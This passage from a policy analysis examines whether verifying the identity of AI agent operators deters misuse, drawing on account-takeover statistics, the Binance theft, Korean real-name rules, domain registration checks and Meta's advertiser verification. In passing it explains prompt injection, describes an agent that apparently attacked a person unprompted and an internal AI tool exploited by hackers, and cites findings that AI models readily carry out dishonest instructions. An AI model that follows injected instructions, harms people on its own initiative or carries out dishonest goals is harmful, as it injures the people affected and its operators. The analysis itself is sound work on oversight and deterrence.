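The $300,000 figure may be too low, because recruiting 10,000 people may require offering each of them more. The Indonesian operator on Idena had just over 1,400 paid accounts. Recruiting 200 people looks much easier, so the limit on agents per identity may matter even more than the table suggests.

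The price of an identity doesn't matter to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who has little reason to rent one for a single agent, or to a thief who takes over a verified account without paying its owner.

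## Account takeover and hijacked agents

The third premise is that the person named is the person in control. This can fail even if the identity check was flawless and the owner has never lent the agent to anyone, because someone can steal a verified agent. The thief pays the owner nothing, and whatever the agent does next is recorded under the owner's name.

### Three gaps between the name and the controller

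An agent can do something its registered owner didn't ask for in three ways. In an account takeover, a thief gains control of the owner's account or device and directs the agent. In prompt injection, text that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the agent follows as if its operator had given them. An agent can also do something that nobody asked for, which Shambaugh considers the most likely explanation for MJ Rathbun's attack on him.

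Binding an agent more strongly to its owner mainly helps against takeover. The biometric check in the design by Lin and colleagues should stop many thieves. But a manipulated agent still runs the registered code, and its registered owner activated it, so its cryptographic proof would be valid. The same would be true of an agent that caused harm unprompted.

In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column for the Korean news site inews24, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) argues that companies need to check what an agent is doing as well as who is connected. For example, an agent that summarises documents does not need access to the whole customer database or permission to send files to any outside address.

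### How many accounts thieves take over

Fraud statistics cover account takeover much better than the other two gaps. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, keeps a national database of cases that its members report. Its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports more than 78,000 takeovers in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. About 90% involved mobile phone products, online shopping accounts or personal credit cards. Members recorded nearly 40,000 takeovers in the first half of 2026, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

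The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts only about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in the United States, with losses of $359.7 million. The gap between the two countries probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in crime, since the FBI relies on complaints from victims and Cifas relies on reports from firms. Losses averaged about $76,500 per complaint, compared with $20,699 for all internet crime.

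The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches at organisations. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 31%. The share involving credentials has fallen, partly because Verizon changed how it classifies cases (Security Point Break, 2026). An attacker who gets in through a software flaw may also end up directing someone else's agent.

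None of these sources gives the annual chance that a thief will take over a particular account. The British figures allow a rough comparison between guilty and innocent account holders, because Cifas also counts misuse by the genuine holder. The misuse figure for the first half of 2026 is an estimate based on Cifas' statement that 13,000 cases of moving criminal money made up 30% of the total.

| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
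|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the genuine holder | 106,000 | about 43,000 |
| Account takeover | 78,000 | 40,000 |
| Identity fraud (using a stranger's details) | 242,000 | 130,000 |
| Genuine holder's share of misuse and takeover | 58% | 52% |
| Genuine holder's share of all three | 25% | 20% |

When someone misuses an existing account, the holder is to blame in slightly more than half of cases. If we include identity fraud, at least three in four cases involve a victim's name. That may overstate the problem, since some identity fraud cases may be applications that firms refused. But these categories could also hide harm by manipulated agents, which a firm might record as misuse by the genuine holder because nobody had stolen the account.

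### Whether trust attracts thieves

Verification could encourage theft by making accounts more useful to thieves. Nobody seems to have compared theft rates for verified and otherwise similar unverified accounts, so the evidence is indirect.

Email filters displaced some spam into accounts that recipients trusted. Google's *An update on our war against account hijackers* (2013) explains that spam filters had become very good at stopping unwanted messages, but that messages from someone the recipient already knew were much more likely to get through. In 2010 spammers began changing their tactics, and Google saw a large increase in fraudulent mail sent from its users' accounts.

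Software signing is a closer parallel to verified agents. A developer proves their identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate. The developer then signs programs with a secret key, and Windows tells users that the program comes from a verified developer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million malicious or unwanted programs that carried signatures. They were able to work out how attackers had obtained 602 of the certificates from recognised authorities:

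| How the attacker got the certificate | Certificates | Malware files per certificate | Average days until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole a developer's key | 284 | 29 | 66 |
| Applied in a real developer's name | 193 | 16 | 25 |
| Applied in an invented name | 125 | 9 | 39 |

(The middle column leaves out certificates found only on programs that were unwanted rather than clearly harmful.)

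Stolen keys were the most common source, and malware signed with them went undetected the longest, as we would expect if a real developer's reputation helps to hide malware. The timing also suggests displacement. After 2012, attackers increasingly used certificates from recognised authorities, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to stricter signature checks in Windows. Once crude fakes stopped working, attackers had more reason to obtain genuine certificates.

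However, the 602 certificates are a small and possibly unusual sample, because Zhao and colleagues could not establish the cause for another 22,650. Their classification also has no category for developers who knowingly sign malware under their own names, so it can't show how often the person named on a certificate was guilty.

Cifas makes a similar claim in Britain, attributing a 3% fall in identity fraud in 2025 to criminals moving towards account takeover. There were about 7,500 fewer identity frauds and 4,400 more takeovers that year, so even if every additional takeover replaced an identity fraud, the move would explain only about 60% of the fall. In the first half of 2026 identity fraud rose by 9%, faster than takeovers, which makes a lasting shift doubtful.

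Good security can reduce account takeovers even though trusted accounts attract hijackers. According to Google figures reported by The Sociable, the number of compromised accounts fell by 99.7% from its summer 2011 peak after the company began assessing the risk of each sign-in attempt. The system looked for signs such as a login from Ireland followed 20 minutes later by one from China, and it did not require users to prove their legal identity.

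### The Binance theft

The largest recent case involving a company's own AI tool is the theft from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that hackers took more than $6.3 billion, and that the exchange closed for several days while it replaced the stolen coins from its reserves. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI dates the attack to about 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later.

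Binance's investigation traced the attack back to June. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes months of preparation in which the hackers deceived employees, gained control of an engineer's computer and used it to exploit an internal AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, dates the use of the tool to 20 October. The tool helped the hackers reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considers the use of the AI tool the only new element of the attack and says no other step required AI.

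It is hard to tell how much the tool contributed, because the account comes mainly from Binance and the hackers destroyed many of their traces as they went. But the tool belonged to Binance and the computer directing it belonged to a Binance engineer, so even a perfect link between the tool and its owner would have led investigators only to victims.

The theft also took place inside a company, where identity is easiest to establish. Tighter limits on what each account and tool could do would have helped Binance more, because they apply no matter who is giving the orders. Segal lists an overly broad permission among the weaknesses the hackers exploited. Lee recommends giving an agent separate permissions for viewing and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages.

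The authorities named a culprit, the hacking group TraderTraitor, without needing a register of AI tools. The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, and that had not stopped it. A group that works for a state can expect little punishment however often others identify it, so its p in the formula for an operator's choice stays close to zero.

Greig reports that investigators and companies tracked the coins rather than the people, and had frozen about $3 billion by early November. The hackers moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency. Elliptic, a firm that traces such payments, warned that a wallet could pass a check and receive stolen funds hours later. An identity check at sign-up has the same limitation.

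### How often a trace leads to a guilty owner

Hijacking makes the name of an agent's verified owner less useful for identifying who misused the agent. Suppose that, of a service's million verified agents, 100 have malicious owners and outsiders have hijacked another 500. If each of these 600 agents commits one harmful act, and investigators pick one act at random and trace it perfectly, the chance that they reach a guilty owner is 100 / 600, or about 17%.

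Suppose that verification deters half the malicious owners and so prevents 50 harmful acts. The hijackers carry on as before, since the name on record isn't theirs. The chance that the named owner is guilty then falls to 50 / 550, or about 9%. If the 50 deterred owners hijacked other people's agents instead, the number of harmful acts would return to 600 and the chance would be about 8%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of five hijacked agents for every malicious owner. With the British ratio of misuse to takeover in 2025, the chance that a traced act leads to a guilty owner would start at 58% and fall to 40% once verification had deterred half the guilty owners. The number of acts per culprit also matters. If each malicious owner in the example committed ten acts and each hijacked agent still committed one, the chance would be two in three. Harm that agents cause unprompted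 would lower the chance. Adding 400 such acts to the original 600 would reduce it to 10%.

A randomly chosen owner has a 100 in a million chance of being malicious. A trace raises that chance to 17%, which is more than 1,600 times as high. That justifies asking the owner questions, but punishing every traced owner would mean punishing five innocent people for each guilty one.

Logs can distinguish hijacked agents from those misused by their owners better than the owner's verified name can. Suppose 500 agents were hijacked and 100 were misused by their owners. If 80% of the hijacked agents leave a sign of interference in the logs, such as an unfamiliar device or an instruction copied from a web page, and 5% of the malicious owners manage to fake one, the owner would be guilty in 5 of the 405 cases with a sign (about 1%) and 95 of the 195 cases without one (about 49%). Investigators could then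 look more closely at the owners in the second group, though about half of them would still be innocent.

### What naming the owner is still good for

Supporters of verification can reply that the name is useful even when the owner is innocent, because investigators can use it to warn the owner. Victims often don't know they need a warning. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, which suggests that their owners hadn't noticed it.

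Knowing who owns an agent also makes it possible to shut off the right access. Binance cancelled the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt its systems, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). Owners who expect to be contacted when their agent causes harm have more reason to secure it.

These benefits depend on someone acting on the information. Certificate authorities know whom they issued certificates to and have a duty to revoke those that attackers abuse. Yet they had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware, and about 40% of the malware signed with certificates from recognised authorities still passed the Windows signature check. A service for agents could keep an excellent register of owners and still be just as slow to suspend a hijacked agent.

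Warning an owner doesn't require their legal name either. A service needs a quick way to reach the owner and a switch that stops the agent, and it could have both even if it knows the owner only by a pseudonym. The legal name matters mainly for punishing or suing the owner, and hijacking makes it least reliable for that purpose.

When someone traces harm to an agent, a rule could reasonably require its owner to pause the agent, preserve its logs and explain who had access to it. The trace alone would not justify presuming that the owner intended the harm. Whether an innocent owner should still be liable for poor security or supervision depends on the legal standard of fault.

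Requiring proof of guilt has a drawback too, since it gives malicious owners a good excuse. In the example, five in six traced owners could truthfully say that someone had hijacked their agent, so guilty owners would sound credible saying the same. This lowers p, the chance of punishment, and weakens deterrence. If investigators pursued only owners whose logs showed no interference, they would still reach 95 of the 100 guilty ones, but only if the logs were complete and hard for owners to alter.

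A harsh presumption could also delay the warnings that make naming useful. The hackers who attacked Binance used sham job interviews, and Segal points out that employees targeted this way have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a problem means admitting they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that anyone at Binance kept quiet, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish staff who come forward. A service for agents could make a similar promise to owners who report a hijacking before anyone complains. Malicious owners would find that harder to exploit, because they would have to report their own agent before anyone noticed the harm.

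## Real-name rules and whether identified people behave better

The fourth premise is that people behave better when others can name them. If this is false, even a perfect register of operators would prevent little misuse. Most of the evidence comes from comments on news sites and edits to web pages, because websites have changed their identity rules often, which lets researchers compare what people wrote before and after.

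### Who can identify the person

*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) divides online identity into traceability, durability and connectedness. Someone is traceable if an observer can link what they write to a real person. Their name is durable if they can't easily replace it, and connected if readers can link it to the rest of their life, such as their family or employer.

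People who post under their own names are identified to the public and risk embarrassment in front of people they know. People who post under a nickname may still be identified to the platform, which can give their details to the police or a court. Someone who keeps the same pseudonym may be unknown to everyone but still has a reputation to lose on that site.

Most checks on people who operate AI agents reveal the operator's identity only to a company. When Anthropic checks an operator's passport, for example, people who deal with the agent don't see the name. The closest precedent is therefore a rule under which platforms knew people's identities but readers didn't.

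### South Korea's rule, 2007 to 2012

South Korea had a real-name rule for five years. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* traces it to a 2004 amendment to the election law that required people to verify their identity before posting on election-related sites. A wider law followed in 2007, after a series of incidents in which anonymous posters had exposed or viciously attacked individuals.

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), an English translation of its 2012 ruling, explains that the law required large sites to verify users before letting them post on public message boards, though users could still post under nicknames. Sites usually paid a credit rating agency to check details such as a person's name and resident registration number. They had to keep the records until six months after a post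 came down, and the regulator could fine a site up to 30 million won for ignoring an order to comply.

At first the law covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Blogs and social networks remained exempt.

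The law's stated purpose was to make users choose their words more carefully by reminding them that the authorities could identify and punish them. This is close to the fourth premise.

According to Poynter (2012), a study by the Korea Communications Commission found that South Korea's real-name rule reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%. If that means percentage points, its importance depends on how common such comments were before. A fall from 2% to 1.1%, for example, would nearly halve their share.

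### Swearing before and after

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, looked more closely at two political forums. On the first, part of a major portal, people wrote under nicknames. The second belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names, so the law should have made little difference there. Cho and Kim searched posts for 34 swear words and compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after. They then made the same comparison for 2006, when there was no such law:

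| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 (law took effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 (law took effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

After the law took effect, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points, or 28%, on the nickname forum and barely changed on the real-name forum. Over the same period a year earlier, it had risen on the nickname forum. These comparisons suggest that the law reduced swearing. However, swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.71 points in 2006 without any change in the law, so the nickname forum's drop could also be ordinary variation.

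Most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up, and existing users didn't have to do anything new. Much of the change in July 2007 may therefore have been in people's awareness that the authorities could trace them. If the fall was real, publicity about existing records could explain some of it.

Cho and Kim also compared users by how often they posted. Among those who posted more than 15 times a month, the share of posts with swear words fell from 2.11% to 1.03%. Among those who posted once, it fell from 19.03% to 16.06%. This suggests the law mainly affected the most active users.

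Their analysis of individuals, which covers 199 people who had sworn in the month before the law, seems to show the opposite. None of those who posted only once a month swore again in the month after, while 58% of the most active did. But Cho and Kim compared each group with the average for all the 2006 swearers, not with similarly active people. The same split could have appeared without a law, because people who post more often have more opportunities to swear again.

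A simpler and more informative comparison gives no sign that the law made people stop swearing. About 32% of the 199 swore again in the month after the law, compared with 30% of 378 people in the same period of 2006. The law could still have made people swear less often, but this measure would miss that because it counts someone who went from twenty outbursts to one the same as someone who didn't change.

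### Why the court struck the rule down

On 23 August 2012 the eight judges of the Constitutional Court unanimously ended the rule. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that they thought it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. *인터넷 실명제* (손 and 정, 2019), a published debate between a lawyer and a law professor, quotes the court's other reasons. The judges found no evidence that defamation and insults had fallen enough to justify restricting speech in advance. They said the authorities could already trace internet addresses, remove posts and prosecute offenders. They added that the rule had driven users to foreign sites, made it harder for foreigners without a registration number to take part and increased the risk of data leaks.

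The move to foreign sites is the kind of displacement described earlier. But the court was concerned with users in general, and there is no figure for how much abuse moved with them.

It is also unclear how many people the rule silenced. *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, a 2010 study by Woo, Nah and Choi, found fewer posts, comments and participants after the rule began. The lawyer in the debate cites it as showing that the number of people posting fell to about a third of its earlier level. According to Cho and Kim, the study used a small sample and covered only ten days on either side of the change. On their nickname forum, the monthly number of participants fell only about 4% over 60 days, from 1,943 to 1,871, then rose well above its earlier level, a rise they attribute to political events.

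The professor in the debate, who supports real names, argues that asking people to sign what they write is gentler than prosecuting them afterwards. He cites an October 2019 poll in which 69.5% of respondents favoured real names for online comments. But his argument depends on real-name rules working, and the Korean evidence that they do is weak.

The court's later rulings have depended on the setting. It struck down the election rule in *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021) but upheld identity checks on public bodies' message boards in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022).

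### Lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its identity rules twice in seven months. Until December 2013, commenters could use any name and easily switch to another. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still display a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's commenting system, which showed people's Facebook names and pictures.

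Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles. They scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", which rises with words such as "because" and "perhaps" and falls with words that express certainty, such as "absolutely". The score is a rough measure of how much reasoning a comment contains, not how polite it is, so a well-argued insult could score highly.

Complexity was highest in the middle period, when people had lasting pseudonyms. To find out whether individuals had changed or careless commenters had left, Moore and colleagues looked at 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. Their scores rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, an earlier study found a gap of 0.32 points between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Scores then fell among the 8,805 people whom Moore and colleagues could follow into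 the real-name period.

Those 8,805 commenters had already linked their Facebook profile to their comments, so they may have been unusually comfortable with being identified. The site had no comparison group, and its moderators may have changed their approach during the middle period. The results suggest that people can write more thoughtfully without showing their names to readers, but they don't prove that pseudonyms work better than real names.

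Moore and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a person with a lasting pseudonym writes for strangers who may disagree and ask for reasons, while the same person using a Facebook name may be writing for friends, who need less persuading.

Evidence from Naver, a Korean portal, is less encouraging about lasting pseudonyms. In March 2020 it began showing each user's past comments to other readers. *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* (Bu) reports that by June Naver was deleting 63.3% fewer malicious comments than at the start of the year, while the total number of comments had hardly changed. But Naver also let users block individual commenters in April and upgraded its automatic filter in June. *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (Lee and Bang, 2021) compared Naver with a rival portal and found that showing past comments made new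 ones longer but no better.

### Requiring an account without a name

Even a disposable account can have a large effect. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis, websites that anyone can edit, hosted by the company Wikia. Each had allowed people to edit without an account and then suddenly began to require one. Nobody had to give a real name. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's existing trend. They estimate these weekly effects for a typical wiki:

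| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others later reversed | 44 | 10 | -77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | -34% |
| New accounts making a first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement looks more successful in percentages than in absolute numbers. A typical wiki avoided 34 bad edits a week and lost 208 good ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad edit does. Vandalism on a fan site can be reversed in seconds, but a harmful act by an AI agent may be impossible to undo.

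The results varied widely. Reversed edits increased on 33 wikis, and kept edits increased on 50. Administrators chose when to introduce the requirement. If they did so during an outbreak of vandalism, some of the fall in reversed edits might have happened anyway.

People who already had accounts also made fewer good edits, although the rule required nothing new of them. Hill and Shaw think edits by casual contributors had prompted regular editors to add and correct things. A strict identity rule for agents could do similar indirect harm if it kept out casual users whose work others build on.

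Since contributors remained anonymous, fear of being named can't explain the fall in vandalism. The more likely cause is the small effort of creating an account, which is part of c in the formula for an operator's choice. That effort would do little to stop software that can fill in a form. An account requirement could therefore deter human contributors while letting agents through.

### People who put their names to abuse

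Some people prefer to be named when they attack someone. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition. The site asked all signers for their real name and address but let them choose whether to display the name. About 29% hid it.

Rost and colleagues used a list of 1,481 words to count insults, swear words and expressions of disgust in petition comments. Commenters who showed their names used slightly more of them, even after allowing for comment length and differences between petitions. The difference was roughly two or three aggressive expressions per hundred comments, compared with an average of about 37. It was larger on controversial petitions, in cases the news media called scandals and among people who wrote about fairness.

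Their explanation is that these commenters thought they were standing up for what was right. Someone who believes a politician deserves contempt has no reason to hide their name, and people who agree take a signed attack more seriously.

The study shows that public naming doesn't reliably restrain people, especially when most readers are on their side. It can't show that displaying a name makes people more aggressive, because participants chose whether to display theirs. It also provides little evidence about checks that identify people only to a platform, since the platform in the study asked everyone for their details.

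### Why the results conflict

The studies measured different behaviours: swearing, reasoning, vandalism and moral outrage. MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* argues that thirty years of experiments don't support the belief that real names consistently improve behaviour. It is more useful to ask what a particular person stands to lose by being named.

Someone about to insult a stranger online may stop if their employer could see that they wrote the comment, even if there is no chance of prosecution. A name that only the platform knows doesn't create that risk of embarrassment, which may be why the Korean rule had at most a modest effect.

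People who are proud of their abuse can benefit from being named. In the formula, the net gain from misuse on a verified service is g - c - pF. If the person values recognition at r, public naming changes this to g + r - c - pF. Suppose naming raises the chance of a penalty of 100 from 1% to 5%. The expected penalty rises by 4, so naming discourages someone who values recognition at 1 but encourages someone who values it at 10.

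Fraud depends more on expected punishment, because a fraudster cares less about what strangers think than about being caught. The Danish DNA database discussed earlier reduced reoffending because it made identification much more likely to lead to an arrest. A real-name rule that doesn't lead to arrests should have less effect.

Two studies of Chinese real-name rules found different effects on more deliberate behaviour. Li and Hui used more than 1.9 million posts from three forums to study a policy that took effect on 1 June 2017. Piracy fell very briefly, then increased in the long run. Users may have been cautious until they saw that nobody was being punished, though that would explain a return to the old level better than an increase. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and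 found that information quality improved on the one that had adopted it. People who post about shares may have had more reason to think that someone would follow up a false claim.

### Operators who delegate

A real-name rule can make an angry commenter pause before posting, but someone running an agent may never have that moment. If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, MJ Rathbun's operator neither asked for the post attacking Shambaugh nor read it before it appeared, so fear of embarrassment could not have led the operator to hold it back.

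Lasting pseudonyms may also work less well for agents. Huffington Post commenters had to answer readers who remembered what they had written. An agent can have a lasting name too, as MJ Rathbun did, but its operator may not care what people think of the agent.

Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for higher reported die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

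In the goal-setting condition, participants could profit from false reports without asking for one. Operators of agents often give similarly open instructions, such as "get me the best price" or "grow my following". Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models were much more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Newer models may refuse more often than those tested, but the finding about vague goals concerns the people giving the instructions.

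These experiments didn't test whether being identified would make delegators more honest. Testing that would require some participants to expect the experimenter to connect the machine's false reports to their names. Behavior in a laboratory task with small sums at stake is also a weak guide to fraud, where the gains and penalties are far larger.

If identification influences operators, it probably does so before the agent acts, when they choose its goal, what it may do without approval and how often to check on it. A service could tell operators at that point that it has their name and may disclose it to anyone the agent harms. It would also need to say that they may be held responsible for results they didn't request. Otherwise, operators could reduce their risk of blame by giving vaguer instructions and reading less of the agent's output.

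## Identity checks on website owners and advertisers

The fifth premise is that people who refuse an identity check have no other route nearly as good. Two cases provide evidence on this: a 2009 rule for Chinese web addresses and Meta's recent checks on advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore. Spammers and fraudulent advertisers are fairly similar to people who would misuse AI agents for money, because they also work in bulk and from anywhere, through services that sign up customers online.

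### China's rule for .cn addresses

An organisation called a registry sets the terms for each web address ending, such as .com or .cn, and companies called registrars sell the addresses. Spammers constantly need new addresses because email filters block the ones they have used.

For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn address cost one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and buyers needed few documents, which made .cn popular with spammers. On 11 December 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, announced stricter rules, which took effect three days later. The rules required buyers to submit paper documents for validation and limited registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars.

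In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the addresses that appeared in spam from November 2009 to March 2010 and looked up when spammers had registered a random sample of 1,000. New spam registrations under .cn nearly disappeared within days of the announcement. Spammers had rarely used Russia's ending, .ru, but they registered a burst of addresses under it in mid-December. By mid-January they were registering about as many there as they previously had under .cn. The total volume of spam did not change.

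The displacement share was therefore close to 1. CNNIC's own records would have shown an almost complete success.

Spammers also had time to adjust. They kept using .cn addresses in their emails for about six weeks after they stopped registering new ones, then switched to .ru within one week in late January. Liu and colleagues think the spammers were using up a stock of addresses they had bought cheaply before the rule. An AI company that checks only new customers would leave a similar stock of unchecked accounts, and an operator who expects the rule can open more in advance.

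It is harder to say how much the identity check contributed to the fall. The lowest price of a .cn address rose to 69 yuan, or about $10, at around the same time. A thousand disposable addresses would have cost a spammer $100 to $150 before and about $10,000 afterwards, even with perfect documents. Much of the fall also came before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers may have had inside knowledge. Registrations had risen in late November, so part of the drop could have been the end of a temporary surge.

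These complications affect what we can conclude about the identity check, but not the finding that spam continued. Spammers soon found a replacement for .cn, whatever drove them away from it.

### Taking addresses away

Liu and colleagues also studied a company that suspended addresses instead of checking buyers. In September 2010 eNom, a large registrar, agreed to work with LegitScript, a firm that verifies online pharmacies, to shut down illegal ones. Spam had advertised 1,223 .com addresses that were registered through eNom and led to online pharmacies. eNom suspended 825 of these (67%), while the owners of 151 (12%) transferred them to another registrar. Most of the transfers happened over three days in late October and involved a single pharmacy network.

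So the spammers lost most of the addresses they had already paid for, whereas the Chinese rule had let them keep such addresses. But only 9% of the pharmacy addresses in the study were registered through eNom, and spammers could buy new ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found no appreciable fall in overall activity.

Suspension also has to be fast to be effective. Liu and colleagues cite research on one large spam network that used each address for less than six days on average, so suspending an address in its second week would have had little effect.

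### Denmark and the INFERMAL study

Denmark's .dk registry also verifies its customers' identities. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a registry that tries to prevent abuse in advance. The study, a project with ICANN, the body that accredits registrars, looked for general patterns across registrars and domain endings and didn't isolate the effect of the Danish check.

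Their data cover 14,474 addresses registered for phishing, which means tricking people into entering passwords or payment details on a fake site. Blocklists had flagged these addresses between August 2023 and January 2024. Nosyk and colleagues used a statistical model to relate the number of phishing addresses in each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending to 14 features. These are some of the differences they found:

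| Feature | Difference in phishing addresses |
|---|---|
| Software can open accounts or register addresses automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Strict restrictions on registration | -63% |
| Email or phone validation before purchase | -70% |
| Free security certificates | -81% |

The result for free certificates illustrates why we shouldn't read these figures as causal effects. A certificate makes a fake site look more trustworthy, and Nosyk and colleagues expected that phishers might value free ones, so offering them seems unlikely to drive phishers away. Registrars that make the offer probably differ from others in ways the model doesn't capture, and the same may be true of registrars and registries with strict restrictions.

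The 63% figure also covers much more than identity checks. It combines 14 kinds of restriction, including rules that limit some domain endings to people in a particular region or profession. Validating an email address or phone number, which doesn't necessarily establish legal identity, was associated with a slightly larger difference.

Restrictions also keep out legitimate customers, and the model did not adjust for how many addresses each registrar sold. In a second analysis, Nosyk and colleagues compared the phishing addresses with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Restrictions reduced the odds that an address was malicious by only 19%. If both figures are accurate, places with restrictions had 63% fewer phishing addresses and about 54% fewer legitimate ones (1 - 0.37 / 0.81 ≈ 0.54). The calculation is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that much of the 63% may reflect fewer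 registrations of every kind.

Even a perfect comparison of registrars could not tell us whether restrictions prevent phishing or move it. Suppose ten registrars of the same size have 100 phishing addresses each, and five of them introduce checks. The checks could have either of these results:

| | Each registrar with checks | Each registrar without checks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
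| After, if phishers give up | 37 | 100 | 685 |
| After, if phishers move | 54 | 146 | 1,000 |

The registrars with checks end up with 63% fewer phishing addresses than the others whether the checks deter phishers or only move them to other registrars. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the change in the total, as Liu and colleagues could for .cn.

The INFERMAL figures give a rough idea of how much the price rise might have mattered in China. In the model, each extra dollar on the ordinary price goes with about 7% fewer phishing addresses, so a rise of $9.90 would roughly halve their number. Losing a $9.90 discount would reduce it by about 98%. The one-yuan price was part of a promotional campaign, so its end could count as either a rise in the ordinary price or a lost discount. Spammers in 2009 may have responded differently from phishers in 2023, but price plausibly explains anywhere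 from half of the fall to nearly all of it.

Automated access was associated with about five times as many phishing addresses, the largest association with phishing. This is worrying for AI agents, which need automated access to most of the services they use. But a service can let software use an account and still require a human to open it. Only four of the 31 registrars behind the phishing addresses allowed automated account creation, while 12 allowed automated registration of addresses.

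### Meta's checks in Taiwan and Singapore

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can see the same advertisers in every country, so it has better evidence on displacement than outside researchers can usually get. In December 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years, which Carrier Management republished.

Most people can advertise on Meta's platforms with an account that requires only an email address or phone number, so a banned advertiser can return under a new name. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response and in 2024 extended the requirement to all advertisers. According to Meta staff, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated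 that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. But the company recovered much of the lost revenue because the blocked ads kept running in other countries. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan was "rerouted" to the other countries the advertiser had chosen, and this "would go for harm as well."

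The advertisers didn't have to do anything for this to happen. An advertiser can select several countries at once, and Meta's software decides where to show the ads. When Taiwan was no longer available, the software showed them more often elsewhere. The cost of the unverified route (c' in the formula for an operator's choice) was therefore practically zero. An operator of AI agents could get the same result with software that automatically sends a task to another model company when the first one refuses it.

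The published account doesn't give the number of scam ads that moved or the amount victims elsewhere lost, so we don't know the displacement share. Recovered revenue is only a rough substitute. The direction of the effect is well supported, though. Meta's staff warned that unless verification applied globally, the company would be relocating scams more than fighting them. Their warning is credible because they were analysing Meta's own data for internal use and the conclusion was awkward for the company.

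A reporter's experiment in November 2025 also found that verification rules blocked ads in some markets but not others. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters created ads that asked whether viewers wanted a 10% weekly return on their money, and told advertising agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules. Three agencies gave him access to accounts for a fee of $30 or less plus a commission. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore because of those markets' verification rules. His ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil instead, where they reached more than 20,000 users and drew more than three dozen inquiries. One attempt doesn't show that the rules always block such ads, but a real fraudster would have had little reason to mind missing two small markets.

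### Taiwan's much larger figures

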